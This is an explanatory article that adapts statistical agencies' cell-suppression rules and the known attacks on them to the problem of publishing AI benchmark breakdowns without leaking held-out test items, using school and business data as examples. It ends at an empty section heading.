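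A few items also matter more on a small test. Each of the 20 hardest FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI held out from OpenAI at the start of 2026 was worth 5 points of the score on that group. Each of ARC Prize's 120 semi-private tasks is worth about 0.8 points.

ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks, since a shrinking gap can mean that the semi-private tasks have become known. This can reveal a large leak but would probably miss a small one. When ARC Prize verifies outside submissions to ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a difference of up to 3 points between the two sets, and three leaked tasks would add only 2.5 points to a score. Yet a single leaked answer could have reversed the order of two leading systems in November 2026, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%, a difference of about half a task.

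## How do statistical agencies decide which figures to hide?

A benchmark owner who wants to hide risky cells in a report must first decide which cells are risky. Statistical agencies have rules for this, and the best-known rules cover business figures, such as turnover by industry and region. Each company's turnover is its *contribution* to a cell, and the agency publishes the sum of these contributions. An intruder is anyone who tries to work out one company's turnover from that sum. Agencies worry most about competitors, who already know a lot about the other companies in their industry.

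### Three rules for a single cell

Under the *minimum frequency rule*, a cell is unsafe if fewer than *n* companies contribute to it. sdcTools gives 3 as the usual value of *n*. With one company, the cell's total is that company's turnover. With two, each can subtract its own turnover from the total to get the other's. With three, subtracting gives a company only the sum of the other two. The rule protects against a contributor who acts alone and wants an exact figure.

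Contributors may also pool what they know. If a cell has four companies, a financial adviser who works for three of them can compute the turnover of the fourth. An agency could raise *n*, but it rarely knows how much an intruder has pooled. sdcTools describes a cell with 100 companies, 99 of which are listed on the stock market and must publish their figures. Anyone can compute the turnover of the last one, but preventing this by raising *n* would mean hiding every cell with 100 companies or fewer, which no agency would want to do.

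Many agencies set the minimum higher than 3. *Statistical disclosure control for HESA*, a review for the UK's Higher Education Statistics Agency, notes that British government bodies use 5, 10 or 20. It attributes these numbers to each organisation's preferences and finds no statistical justification for a minimum above 3.

Counting companies is not enough when one of them is much larger than the rest. Suppose a region has 51 mining companies, and one of them accounts for 99% of the turnover. The total is then a close estimate of that company's turnover, and a rival in the next region probably knows which company it is. The *(n,k) dominance rule* covers this case. Let *X* be the cell's total and *x*₁, *x*₂, and so on the contributions, from largest to smallest. The cell is unsafe if

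*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > (*k*/100) *X*.

With *n* = 1 and *k* = 90, the mining cell is unsafe because the largest company has more than 90% of the turnover. This version of the rule protects against an outsider who can identify the largest company and needs only an estimate of its turnover.

Under the (1,90) rule, agencies hide a cell if one company contributes more than 90% of its total. This doesn't stop the second-largest company from closely estimating the largest company's contribution. In an example from sdcTools, a cell's total is 100,000 and its two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. The cell is safe under the rule because the largest company contributes only half of the total. But the second-largest company can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and conclude that the largest contributes at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high.

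The *p% rule* starts from this second-largest company. Its best upper estimate of *x*₁ is *X* − *x*₂, which is too high by exactly the combined turnover of all the smaller companies. The cell is unsafe if that error is less than *p* percent of the largest contribution:

*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) *x*₁.

In the example, the smaller companies have a turnover of 1,000, or 2% of 50,000, so the cell is unsafe for any *p* above 2. The rule also protects against any other intruder acting alone, because no other contributor or outsider can get a closer estimate by subtraction.

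A dominance rule with *n* = 2 takes the second-largest company into account, but sdcTools still favors the p% rule. The dominance rule compares the intruder's error with the cell's total, whereas the p% rule compares it with the turnover of the company at risk, so the dominance rule hides some cells unnecessarily. Suppose the total is 110,000 and the two largest contributions are 52,000 and 50,000. The second-largest company would estimate the largest's turnover at 60,000, which is 15.4% too high, so the cell is safe at *p* = 10. The matching dominance rule has *k* = 90.9, which limits the two companies' combined turnover to 100,000. Their actual combined turnover is 102,000, so the agency would have to hide the cell.

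Intruders may also have a rough idea of what the small companies earn. *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack* (Cox, 2009) describes a stricter version of the p% rule for an intruder who can estimate any contribution to within *q* percent. This version replaces *p*/100 in the formula with *p*/*q*. At *p* = 10 and *q* = 50, the smaller companies in the last example would need a combined turnover of at least 10,400 (20% of 52,000), but they have only 8,000, so the cell becomes unsafe. Canada has used this version for its annual census of manufactures.

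Whichever rule an agency picks, it first has to count all of a company's branches as one contributor. Otherwise, a cell could appear to have three contributors when all three belong to the same company.

### Why agencies keep *p* secret

sdcTools calls it essential to keep the parameters of the dominance and p% rules confidential. The last example shows why. Suppose the agency publishes the total of 110,000, and the second-largest company knows that *p* is 10. The company can infer that the cell passed the test, so the smaller companies must have at least 10% of the largest company's turnover. The 60,000 that remains after subtracting its own turnover must therefore be at least 1.1 times the largest contribution, which puts that contribution at 54,545 or less. This estimate is only 4.9% too high, although the rule was supposed to keep every estimate at least 10% off.

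### Choosing more cells to hide

Hiding the unsafe cells is *primary suppression*. Complementary suppression then keeps readers from recovering them by subtraction. In 2001, Fischetti and Salazar, in *Solving the Cell Suppression Problem on Tabular Data with Linear Constraints*, illustrated it with a table of business investment in millions of guilders:

| | Activity I | Activity II | Activity III | Total |
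|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 20 | 8 | 17 | 45 |
| Region B | 50 | 19 | 32 | 101 |
| Region C | 10 | 22 | 12 | 44 |
| Total | 80 | 49 | 61 | 190 |

The agency considers the 22 for activity II in region C confidential. If it hides only that cell, a reader can compute it by subtracting the other cells in its row or column from the total. So the agency must hide at least one more cell in the column, such as the 8 in region A, and one more in the row, such as the 12 for activity III. A reader could still compute the 8 from its row total and the 12 from its column total, so the agency also hides the 17 where that row and column meet, and the four blanks form the corners of a rectangle.

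The agency next computes the feasibility interval of the confidential cell. To raise the 22 without changing any total, a reader has to lower the 8 and the 12 and raise the 17 by the same amount. The 8 can fall only to 0, so the confidential cell can be at most 30. Lowering the 22 means lowering the 17 equally, and the 17 can also fall only to 0, so the cell must be at least 5.

The agency then compares this interval with the cell's *protection levels*, which set how far the interval must extend below and above the true value. Fischetti and Salazar require 5 below and 8 above, so the interval must start at 17 or lower and end at 30 or higher. The interval from 5 to 30 meets both requirements, the upper one exactly.

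If the interval had been too narrow, the agency would have had to hide more cells and compute it again. For example, if the agency required the interval to extend at least 10 above the true value of 22, instead of 8, it would have to reach 32. Also hiding the figures for activities II and III in region B would widen the interval to 0–34.

The required levels follow from the rule that made the cell unsafe. For the p% rule, the upper protection level is

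(*p*/100) *x*₁ − (*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂).

For the cell with contributions of 50,000 and 49,000 and a total of 100,000, the upper protection level at *p* = 10 is 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000. The feasibility interval must then reach at least 104,000. At that value, the second-largest company would estimate the largest contribution as 104,000 − 49,000 = 55,000, which is 10% too high. Agencies often use the same number for the lower protection level.

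When an agency uses only a minimum frequency rule, sdcTools recommends a protection level of zero, because that rule is meant to prevent only exact disclosure. This can leave very little uncertainty about a hidden figure. *Statistical disclosure control for HESA* presents an invented table of students by country and qualification as an example of successful suppression with a minimum of three. None of the table's seven blank cells can be computed exactly, but a reader can work out from the totals that Northern Ireland has one, two or three students in one of the hidden research categories (the true number is two).

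Someone with outside knowledge can also narrow a feasibility interval. The confidential investment figure can be 30 only if activity II had no investment in region A, so a reader who knows it had some can rule out 30. Fischetti and Salazar point out that if readers know every hidden value to within 50%, the interval shrinks from 5–30 to 18–26. The narrower interval would no longer meet the protection levels, so an agency has to include such knowledge in the calculation from the start.

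Contributors also know their own figures. If a row has only two blanks and each contains a single company, either company can subtract its own turnover and the published figures from the row total to learn the other's turnover, however wide the intervals are. τ-ARGUS, the table-protection software described by sdcTools, does not accept such a row.

### Finding the cheapest pattern

An agency usually has many safe patterns to choose from and wants the one that loses the least information. To state this as an optimisation problem, Fischetti and Salazar give each cell *i* a weight *w*ᵢ for how much its loss would matter. Let *z*ᵢ be 1 if the agency hides the cell and 0 if it publishes it. The problem is to

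minimise the sum of *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ over all cells,

subject to two conditions for every sensitive cell *s* with true value *a*ₛ and protection levels *L*ₛ and *U*ₛ:

lowest feasible value ≤ *a*ₛ − *L*ₛ and highest feasible value ≥ *a*ₛ + *U*ₛ.

An agency can also require a minimum width for the interval.

In the investment table, each cell's weight is its value, so the four blanks have a total weight of 8 + 22 + 17 + 12 = 59. A rectangle that uses activity I instead of activity III would also be safe, but it would hide more value, 60 in total. If every cell had the same weight, the two rectangles would tie. According to sdcTools, equal weights often lead to patterns that hide many large cells, which tend to be the ones users need most.

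The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Fischetti and Salazar's algorithm selects a suppression pattern that loses little information, then computes the feasibility interval of each sensitive cell, as an attacker would. If an interval is too narrow, the algorithm adds a constraint that rules out this pattern and others with the same weakness, then selects a new one. When every interval is wide enough and no remaining pattern would lose less information, the solution is optimal.

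They solved all ten real tables that statistical offices had given them, using a PC with 32 megabytes of memory. A two-way table with 16,514 cells took about a minute. A four-way table with 4,992 cells took 82 minutes, and four sets of linked tables, each with roughly 1,100 to 1,250 cells, took between 20 and 44 minutes each. On the four-way table, the quick approximate method they ran first lost 90% more information than necessary. They also tested the algorithm on 1,160 randomly generated three-way and four-way tables. They solved nearly all the random three-way tables within three hours each, but only six of ten in one group of 8 × 6 × 6 tables.

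For larger tables, agencies use approximate methods. One method in τ-ARGUS splits a large table into smaller ones, finds the best pattern of blanks for each, and coordinates the blanks where the smaller tables overlap. It can protect a detailed two-way table of more than 800,000 cells in about an hour.

### Patterns that look safe

Some agencies have chosen complementary cells by hand, or with programs that imitate the manual method. Cox shows how this can go wrong with a table of counts in which any count from 1 to 4 is sensitive:

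| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | hidden | hidden | hidden | 9 | 20 |
| Row 2 | 6 | hidden | hidden | 6 | 20 |
| Row 3 | hidden | 5 | 5 | hidden | 15 |
| Row 4 | hidden | 5 | 6 | hidden | 25 |
| Total | 18 | 21 | 18 | 23 | 80 |

Every row and column with a blank has at least two, and the blanks in each add up to 5 or more, so no single subtraction reveals a hidden figure. But the blanks in the first two rows add up to 11 + 8 = 19, and those in the second and third columns add up to 11 + 7 = 18. The first group contains every cell in the second plus the one in the top left corner, which must therefore be 19 − 18 = 1.

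Cox's remedy is to choose the suppression pattern with a mathematical model that includes the protection levels, as Fischetti and Salazar do. If an agency had checked the feasibility intervals before publication, it would have noticed that this cell's interval contained only one value.

Splitting a large table into smaller ones can leave sensitive cells with too little protection, because the equations of the whole table can narrow an interval that looked wide enough in each part. sdcTools reports a test on German turnover tax statistics in which researchers computed the intervals from the full set of equations. About 4% of the sensitive cells fell short of their protection levels with the better of two methods, and about 6% with the faster one. The handbook chapter treats this as a tolerable risk, since the calculation takes considerable effort and in some cases only another contributor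 could exploit the result.

### Publishing the intervals

An agency might publish the feasibility intervals in place of the blanks, since a skilled reader can compute them anyway and publishing them would help everyone else. Cox warns that this can reveal the hidden values completely. His example is a square of four hidden cells, with 10 and 5 in the first row and 7 and 8 in the second. Suppose the agency computes the intervals assuming that intruders know each value to within 50%. The 5 can then vary by at most 2.5 in either direction, which limits the other three cells to the same range of movement. The published intervals would be 7.5–12.5, 2.5–7.5, 4.5–9.5 and 5.5–10.5, and their midpoints are the true values.

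Cox proves that this happens in any table, however complex, if the assumed knowledge extends equally far above and below each true value. He suggests randomly shifting the ends of the intervals, but this can make some intervals narrower, which helps an intruder who knows or can guess *p*.

For a hidden cell with a single company, the p% rule guarantees that the interval extends at least *p* percent to either side of the true value. If the published interval is 2–15, a reader who knows that *p* is 20 can work out that the true value is at most 15/1.2 = 12.5 and at least 2/0.8 = 2.5. Keeping *p* secret may not prevent this, because each interval also puts an upper limit on *p*. A large census has many such intervals, and the lowest limit could be close to *p* itself. According to sdcTools, however, nobody has implemented the method of publishing intervals, partly because most users are thought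 to prefer actual figures.

### What the blanks themselves reveal

Feasibility intervals include every value that fits the published totals. A reader who also knows how the agency chose the blanks can rule some of these values out. Nabar and Mishra (2010), in *Releasing Private Contingency Tables*, give an example with the number of people who carry a certain gene, by eye and hair colour:

| | Blonde | Brown | Black | Total |
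|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue eyes | hidden | hidden | hidden | 110 |
| Other eyes | hidden | hidden | hidden | 105 |
| Total | 55 | 105 | 55 | 215 |

From the totals alone, a reader can tell only that the blonde and black-haired cells are each between 0 and 55, and the brown-haired cells between 0 and 105. The reader can learn more if they know that the agency hides all counts of 5 or less, plus as few other cells as possible. One or two sensitive cells would have required at most four blanks. The table has six, so at least three cells must be sensitive. No column can contain two of them, because its total would then be at most 10. So each column has exactly one sensitive cell, and only two arrangements fit the row totals. The reader now knows that every blonde or black-haired cell is either 0–5 or 50–55, and every brown-haired cell is either 0–5 or 100–105.

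A reader with general knowledge about the gene may then be able to guess which arrangement is right. If it is the one with few carriers among blue-eyed people with brown hair, at least 100 carriers have brown hair and eyes of another color. If exactly 100 people have that combination, all of them carry the gene.

Minami and Abe (2019), in *Algorithmic Matching Attacks on Optimally Suppressed Tabular Data*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general attack on any *deterministic* algorithm, meaning one that always hides the same cells when given the same table. The attacker lists every way of filling in the blanks that fits the totals, then runs the agency's algorithm on each completed table. If the algorithm hides different cells from those hidden in the published table, that completed table can't be the original. The remaining tables give a narrower range of possible values for each hidden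 cell.

To test the attack, they generated 50 random square tables of counts in each of four sizes. They treated counts below 5 as sensitive and required each sensitive cell's feasibility interval to have a width of at least 8. A cell became unsafe if the attack reduced its interval below that width:

| Cells per table | Sensitive cells | Unsafe after the attack | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
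| 16 | 104 | 48 (46%) | 6 |
| 25 | 170 | 117 (69%) | 16 |
| 36 | 230 | 190 (83%) | 75 |
| 49 | 271 | 226 (83%) | 92 |

In the two larger table sizes, the attack recovered about a third of all sensitive cells exactly. Its average running time rose from 1.4 seconds for tables with 16 cells to 9 minutes for tables with 36. The attack applies only to tables of counts where the agency requires the same minimum width for every sensitive cell.

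The test tables also favoured the attacker somewhat. Minami and Abe generated only tables whose blanks depended on four or fewer independent unknowns, according to their later talk in Japanese, *表データの最適セル秘匿処理に対するマッチング攻撃とその防御手法の検討* (2021). With more unknowns, an attacker would have to check many more ways of filling in the blanks.

The usual defence is to keep the exact parameters secret. *Frequency tables* advises agencies to explain their methods to the public but withhold these values. Minami and Abe consider this weak protection. The source code of τ-ARGUS is public, and researchers who use an agency's secure facilities need to know its rules to get their own tables approved. There are also few plausible values for a minimum count, so an attacker can try them all.

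The other defence is to make the algorithm unpredictable. In the 2021 talk, Minami and Abe tried adding a randomly chosen decoy to the sensitive cells before computing the pattern. In tables with 36 cells, this lowered the share of unsafe cells only from 82.4% to 70.4% and raised the share of hidden cells from 23% to 27%. They then considered choosing at random among several equally good patterns. An intruder would have to search every choice the algorithm could have made, and in their experiment the search did not finish. *Matching Attacks on Non-deterministic Algorithms for Cell Suppression Problem for Tabular Data* (2022) calls randomisation promising but reports that an expanded form of the attack still works against it.

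### When a refusal is informative

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in databases that answer questions one at a time. A *query auditor* checks each question and withholds the answer if it would reveal something about an individual when combined with earlier answers. Nabar and Mishra point out that a table with blanks is a special case, in which each cell is a question about a sum and each blank is a withheld answer.

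A refusal reveals information if the decision to refuse depends on the answer. Suppose a cell covers two people, and the auditor reveals how many of them carry a gene unless that number would show whether each person carries it. The auditor answers if the number is one and refuses if it is zero or two. Anyone who gets a refusal learns that either both people carry the gene or neither does, and if the gene is rare, almost certainly neither does.

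The remedy is *simulatability*, which means that the auditor uses only information the person asking already has to decide whether to answer. That person could then have predicted a refusal, so they learn nothing from it. A minimum frequency rule meets this condition if the number of companies in each cell is public. The p% rule doesn't, because it depends on the companies' turnover, and neither does a method that chooses complementary cells by their values.

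Nabar and Mishra design a method that does meet it for data in which each person's value is 0 or 1. The method uses general knowledge about the population to estimate how likely a cell's value is to reveal too much about someone, and hides the cell if the risk is too high. But it sometimes hides a cell whose actual value would have been harmless. It also assumes that the agency and the intruder have the same general knowledge. Without an assumption like this, even a grand total could be too revealing to publish, because it might greatly change the beliefs of a badly misinformed person.

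### Several tables from the same data

All of these methods are harder to apply when an agency publishes more than one table. The agency may blank a cell in one table to protect a neighbouring cell, but publish the same cell in another table where it isn't needed for protection. A reader who compares the two tables can fill in the blank and then compute the neighbour's value. To prevent this, sdcTools describes a procedure called backtracking. The agency protects the first table, carries its blanks over to every other table that contains the same cells, and then protects those tables. If this creates new blanks in cells that also appear in the first table, the agency protects that table again, and continues until no table needs further changes.

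Regular publications have a similar problem. If a company's turnover hardly changes from year to year, last year's published figure is a good estimate of this year's hidden one. An agency can reuse last year's pattern of hidden cells and also hide newly sensitive ones, but the tables then lose more information over time.

Backtracking works only for cells that appear in the tables. A reader can subtract one table from another to create a cell that appears in neither, like the men working 20 to 24 hours a week in the handbook's example. Agencies reduce this risk by using the same standard categories in all their publications, but they can't remove it. *Statistical disclosure control for HESA* calls differencing the biggest problem in the field and one without a solution. An agency with 1,000 earlier tables could compare a new table with each of them, but a reader could also combine the new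 table with any of 499,500 pairs of earlier tables, or with any of a far larger number of groups of three.

The practical response is to set a higher minimum count. With a minimum of three, many cells contain three, four or five people, and two such cells can easily differ by one person. With a minimum of 10,000, that would be unlikely, but the agency could publish very little. The review finds no agreement on what the minimum should be between these extremes.

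*Frequency tables* states that cell suppression does not protect tables of counts against differencing, and that this can be a serious problem when an agency produces more than one table from the same data. According to the chapter, an agency can prevent readers from undoing the suppression only if it hides enough complementary cells and hides the same cells in every linked table. This consistency is much harder to ensure when the agency publishes many tables.

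## What happens when these rules are applied to a benchmark report?

Statistical agencies designed their rules for figures such as turnover, where one company's contribution can be a thousand times another's. In a benchmark report, each item adds 1 to a cell's total if the model passes it and 0 if it fails. Having only two possible values makes the rules simpler but leaves gaps in them. The versions for test items below are newly derived from the agencies' formulas, and no agency or benchmark owner has endorsed them.

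### From turnover to passes and fails

The minimum frequency rule needs the least change. The benchmark's owner counts items instead of companies and hides any cell with fewer than a set number of items.

The p% rule subtracts the two largest contributions from the total and compares the remainder with *p* percent of the largest. If a cell has one or two passes, nothing remains, so the cell is unsafe for any *p* above 0. If it has three passes, the remainder is 1, equal to the largest contribution, so the cell is safe for any *p* up to 100. An agency has to keep its *p* secret, but a benchmark owner gains nothing from secrecy, because a *p* of 5 flags the same cells as a *p* of 50.

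Anyone who knows which items a system failed also knows which it passed, so the owner should apply the rule to fails as well:

| Rule | Cells it flags when items are pass or fail |
|---|---|
| Minimum frequency of 5 | Fewer than 5 items |
| (1,90) dominance | Exactly 1 pass |
| p% rule, *p* up to 100 | 1 or 2 passes |
| p% rule on passes and fails | 1 or 2 passes, or 1 or 2 fails |

The last version protects against a reader who already knows some of the outcomes. Suppose a system passed 2 of the 12 items in a cell. A reader who knows which two can conclude that it failed the other ten. If a cell has at least three passes and three fails, a reader must know at least three outcomes to work out the rest.

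However, the p% rule treats a score of 0% or 100% on 50 items as safe, although either score is a group disclosure that reveals all 50 outcomes. In a cell with no passes, both the remainder and the largest contribution are 0, and 0 is not less than *p* percent of 0. The owner needs a separate rule for scores of 0% and 100%.

American schools face the same problem when all the pupils in a group pass or fail a test. *Statistical Methods for Protecting Personally Identifiable Information in Aggregate Reporting* (2010), a guide from the US education statistics agency NCES, suggests replacing very high and very low percentages with ranges. For a group of 41 to 100 pupils, a school would report "95% or more" or "5% or less". On a benchmark slice of 50 items, "95% or more" could mean zero, one or two failures. For groups of 10 to 20, the top range has to start at 80% to leave the same uncertainty.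 The ranges help only if a reader can't compute the exact score from other slices.

When items carry different numbers of points, the original p% rule becomes useful again. Suppose a slice has one long project worth up to 100 points and four short questions worth up to 2 points each. A system earns 80 points on the project and 2, 2, 1 and 1 on the questions, for a total of 86. Subtracting the two largest contributions leaves 4 points. At *p* = 10, the cell is unsafe because 4 is less than 10% of 80. The short questions are worth at most 8 points together, so anyone who sees the total can tell that the project earned between 78 and 86. At *p* = 4, the cell would be safe, so both the choice of *p* and keeping it secret matter again.

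### Protecting the 40-item table

In the 40-item table, the owner hides cells with fewer than five items, and only the single chemistry item with a figure falls below that minimum. To protect it, the owner must hide three more cells that form a rectangle with it. Suppose the owner decided before scoring any system that readers most need the physics breakdown. The owner then hides the biology cells and leaves physics visible:

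| | Text | Figure | Both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | hidden (12 items) | hidden (6 items) | 12 of 18 |
| Chemistry | hidden (11 items) | hidden (1 item) | 9 of 12 |
| Physics | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| All subjects | 21 of 28 | 6 of 12 | 27 of 40 |

Let *c* be 1 if the system passed the chemistry item with a figure and 0 if it failed. The chemistry total leaves 9 − *c* passes for the text items. The figure column has 6 passes, 2 of them in physics, which leaves 4 − *c* for biology. The biology text cell must then have 8 + *c*. Both values of *c* are possible:

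| | Biology text | Biology figure | Chemistry text | Chemistry figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the system passed the item | 9 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| If the system failed the item | 8 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Each row agrees with every published number, so the reader can't tell whether the system passed. The feasibility interval runs from 0 to 1, the widest possible for one item.

A reader who does this calculation loses little other information, because they know the number of passes in each of the other hidden cells to within one. For example, accuracy on biology items with a figure is either 50.0% or 66.7%. Most readers won't do the calculation and will see only four blank cells.

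Hiding the physics cells instead of the biology cells would protect the chemistry item with a figure equally well and affect only 22 items instead of 30. That item could still be a pass or a fail, because the published numbers would fit either 2 or 3 passes on physics items with a figure. A stricter owner might require at least three passes and three fails in each published cell, which rules out any cell with fewer than six items. This owner would have to hide the physics cells, because the system failed only one physics text item and passed only two physics items with a figure. Both biology cells meet the requirement, so the owner could publish them.

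### When a developer publishes one of the hidden scores

Suppose the owner sends the developer a full breakdown of their system's results, and the developer announces that the system scored 72.7% on text-only chemistry items. That is 8 of 11, so the ninth chemistry pass must be the item with a figure. The reader can then fill in the biology cells too, because all four blanks depended on the same unknown. A claim of "just over 70%" would reveal the same thing, because the only other possible score was 9 of 11, or 81.8%.

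The developer may see no harm in quoting their own score. Ritchie and Smith (2018), in *Confidentiality and linked data*, describe a similar weakness in government data, where other organisations hold exact copies of some of the data and may leave them relatively unprotected if they don't consider them confidential. The benchmark owner has to agree with developers beforehand which scores the developers may publish, or give them no more detail than everyone else gets, because choosing better cells to suppress after the announcement can't fix the problem.

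### Hiding the same cells for every system

A ranking of ten systems contains ten versions of the table, one for each system. Because all ten systems are tested on the same items, a rule that requires a minimum number of items per cell flags the same cells in every version. A rule based on outcomes can flag different cells for different systems, and those differences reveal information about the outcomes.

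Suppose the owner hides a 12-item cell whenever it has fewer than three passes or fewer than three fails. If readers can see the cell for nine systems but not for the tenth, and it wasn't hidden to protect another hidden cell, the tenth system must have passed at most 2 items or at least 10. If that system scores well on everything else, 10 or more is the obvious guess.

The choice of complementary cells can also narrow the possible values of the hidden counts. In Connecticut's school data, EdSight hides counts of 5 or less but leaves zeros visible. If this leaves only one blank in a row or column, EdSight also hides the "next highest value". Take a row with a total of 36 and visible counts of 10 and 12. The two blanks add up to 14. One of them is between 1 and 5, so the other is between 9 and 13. But if the second blank was the smallest remaining count, it can't be more than 10. The two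 hidden counts must be 4 and 10, or 5 and 9.

Tennessee has a similar rule for some school discipline rates. When only one ethnic group's rate is hidden, the State of Tennessee's *2024-25 Report Card Suppression Rules* (2025) require hiding the next lowest rate as well in certain cases. A reader who knows the rule learns something about how the second group's rate compares with the visible ones. The matching attack exploits the same weakness more systematically. A benchmark owner can avoid this weakness by using only the item counts to choose which cells to hide, before scoring any system.

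Published averages are another reason to treat all systems alike. If the owner reports that 60% of ten systems passed a one-item cell, and readers can see that five of the other nine passed it, the tenth must have passed too. Hiding the cell for all ten systems would prevent this subtraction, but readers could still tell from the average how difficult the item is, so the owner has to hide the average as well.

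But a pattern that works for one system can fail for another. Suppose a second system passes 9 of the 12 items with a figure: all six in biology, the one in chemistry, and two in physics. A reader subtracts the two visible physics passes from the total and finds 7 passes on the 7 hidden items, which reveals the result of each one. To protect this system, the owner could hide the physics cells too, but would have to do so for every system, because readers could otherwise tell from the extra blanks that this system's results were unusual.

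The more systems a ranking has, the more likely at least one is to have results like these. If each system had a 5% chance of exposing a hidden item, independently of the others, a ranking of 33 systems would have an 82% chance of at least one exposure. Strong systems are the most likely to expose an item because they have few fails to spread among the hidden cells. If a system passes all 40 items, no choice of hidden cells can protect its outcomes unless the owner also replaces its overall score with a range.

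### Is any slice large enough?

Publishing only large slices does not always prevent disclosure. In the sdcTools example, a cell covers 100 companies, 99 of which publish their own figures. Anyone can add up those 99 figures and subtract the sum from the cell total to find the last company's figure.

A developer who has logged the prompts and replies can be in the same position. Suppose a slice has 100 programming tasks, and the developer can check 99 of the system's solutions by running them. If 72 of those work and the owner reports a score of 73%, the system must have passed the last task. If the owner raises the minimum to 101 items, a developer who can grade 100 of them can still work out the remaining result.

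The protection a slice gives depends on how many of its items the developer can't grade. If the developer can grade 95 of a slice's 100 items, the slice protects the other five no better than a five-item slice would. The owner usually doesn't know which items the developer can grade, so they can't set a minimum slice size that is sure to work. The items the developer can't grade also tend to be the hardest, and their outcomes are the most useful to a developer who can't find the answers.

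Large slices do make the subtraction less reliable. If the developer grades each item correctly 99% of the time, the chance of grading 99 items without a mistake is only 37%, compared with 91% for the nine items the developer must grade in a slice of ten. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance of grading all 99 correctly rises to 91%. A larger minimum slice size therefore helps against a developer whose grading is imperfect, but much less against one who can run the code or check an exact number.

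### The cost to small groups

A minimum size hides the slices with the fewest items, which often cover unusual subjects or rare hazards. The 222 private Greek exam questions described earlier fall into 30 combinations of subject and format, an average of about seven questions each. With a minimum of ten, at least eight combinations would be too small to publish, even before the owner hid any complementary cells.

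A rule that requires three fails also hides very good results. Suppose a system refuses 49 of 50 requests for help with a dangerous chemical and answers the other. An auditor would want to know about that answer, but the rule would hide the 98% score because the slice contains only one fail. As systems improve, the owner would have to hide more of the table.

School reports show how unevenly these losses can fall. US law requires states to report test results for groups such as pupils with disabilities, but not when a group is too small to protect its members' privacy or give reliable results. Shear, Whitfield and Nath (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Sample Size and Reliability*, calculated how many of Colorado's elementary schools had enough test scores in 2019 under the state's minimum of 16 pupils and under a minimum of 10:

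| Pupils | Schools with at least 16 | Schools with at least 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| With individual education plans | 65.2% | 80.4% |
| Learning English as another language | 48.8% | 60.4% |

The choice of minimum hardly affects the results for all pupils, but it determines whether 15% of the schools have a result for pupils with individual education plans, which schools write for pupils with disabilities. Colorado's minimum for measures of pupils' progress is 20. Only 16.5% of elementary schools had at least 20 pupils with such plans, while 61.8% had at least 10.

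Parents would have learned little from some of the missing results. Shear and colleagues estimate that if every school had ten pupils with individual education plans, only about a third of the variation in the schools' average progress would reflect real differences between them, and the rest would be chance. A benchmark score based on ten items is also imprecise, so a customer may lose less information than it seems when that score is hidden. This argument is weaker for safety tests, where a single dangerous reply can matter even if nobody can estimate how often it would happen.

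Complementary suppression can hide the results of large groups too. The Colorado Independent's *Data privacy worries shield thousands of Colorado test scores from public scrutiny* reports that after Colorado tightened its rules in 2015, the state withheld about 4,000 results from one round of tests, more than a quarter of the total. One was the ninth-grade English result of a high school where more than 300 pupils had taken tests. The state withheld it because readers could otherwise have worked out the hidden result of a smaller school in the same district by subtracting the other schools' results from the district total. The state also withheld another school's results because too few of its pupils had scored badly.

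By 2019, parents could not see how Latino pupils had done at 26 schools in Denver and 31 in the neighbouring Jeffco district, according to Chalkbeat's *How are Colorado schools doing?* (2019). Civil rights groups campaigned for the state to publish more. The Colorado Independent's *A bastion of student data privacy, Colorado yields a bit to demands* (2018) reports that an outside review had already concluded that Colorado was right to change its rules but could release more without endangering privacy.

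Business statistics can lose even more detail. The US publishes employment and wage figures by industry and area in a series called the QCEW. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) reports that over 60% of the series' more than 3.6 million cells are hidden. Guidance from FACS NSW, an Australian government site, suggests a table is unlikely to be fit for purpose if more than a quarter of its cells are hidden, and recommends trying broader categories. The protected 40-item table hides four of its six cells.

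Merging chemistry and physics would leave no cell below the minimum, but readers could no longer compare the two subjects by format. If the owner kept the separate totals for chemistry and physics, the merged table would contain the same information as one with those four cells hidden.

### Did anyone recover the hidden figures?

In 2010, NCES reviewed the school reports of all 50 states and the District of Columbia. In 38 states, the reports left out results for small groups but gave the counts and percentages for all pupils and for the remaining groups. A reader could use these to calculate the missing results. NCES notes that this sometimes reveals how an individual pupil did.

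Complementary suppression within one school's report was not enough either. NCES gives an example of a school with 27 White third-graders, two Native American and one Black. The school's report hides the reading results of all three groups. But the district has only one other school with a third grade, and both that school and the district publish their results. Across the district, one of the 16 Black third-graders scored at the lowest level. None of the 15 at the other school did, so that student must be the only Black third-grader at the first school.

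A benchmark with public and private items can have the same problem. Suppose the owner hides the private chemistry score but publishes the chemistry scores for the public items and for both sets together. A reader can subtract the public passes from the combined passes to get the private passes. Hiding the public score would not help if readers could run the public items themselves and get the same results.

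Public health websites provide more direct evidence, because researchers have tried to recover real hidden counts from them. *Privacy Protection and Aggregate Health Data* (Matthews, Harel and Aseltine, 2016) reports on 35 state-affiliated systems in the US, many of which let users build their own tables. The researchers spent at most 30 minutes on each system that hid small counts, and recovered hidden values from nine. Some of the recovered cells contained a single person. Another 18 systems did not appear to hide any counts, and only six showed no immediate problem.

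These cases show that hidden figures are often easy to recover, but not that anyone has used them to harm a pupil or patient. Colorado's education department said it had received no privacy complaints under its earlier, looser rules. In Colorado FOIC's *Transparency advocates say Colorado hides too much data on school performance*, a campaigner objected that the state had shown no real case of someone using its data to identify a child. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because subtracting published figures leaves no trace, and a benchmark owner would be equally unlikely to notice it. Unlike most people who read a school report, AI developers also have a commercial reason to look for test items and the skills to do it.

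### What a passive reader still can't work out

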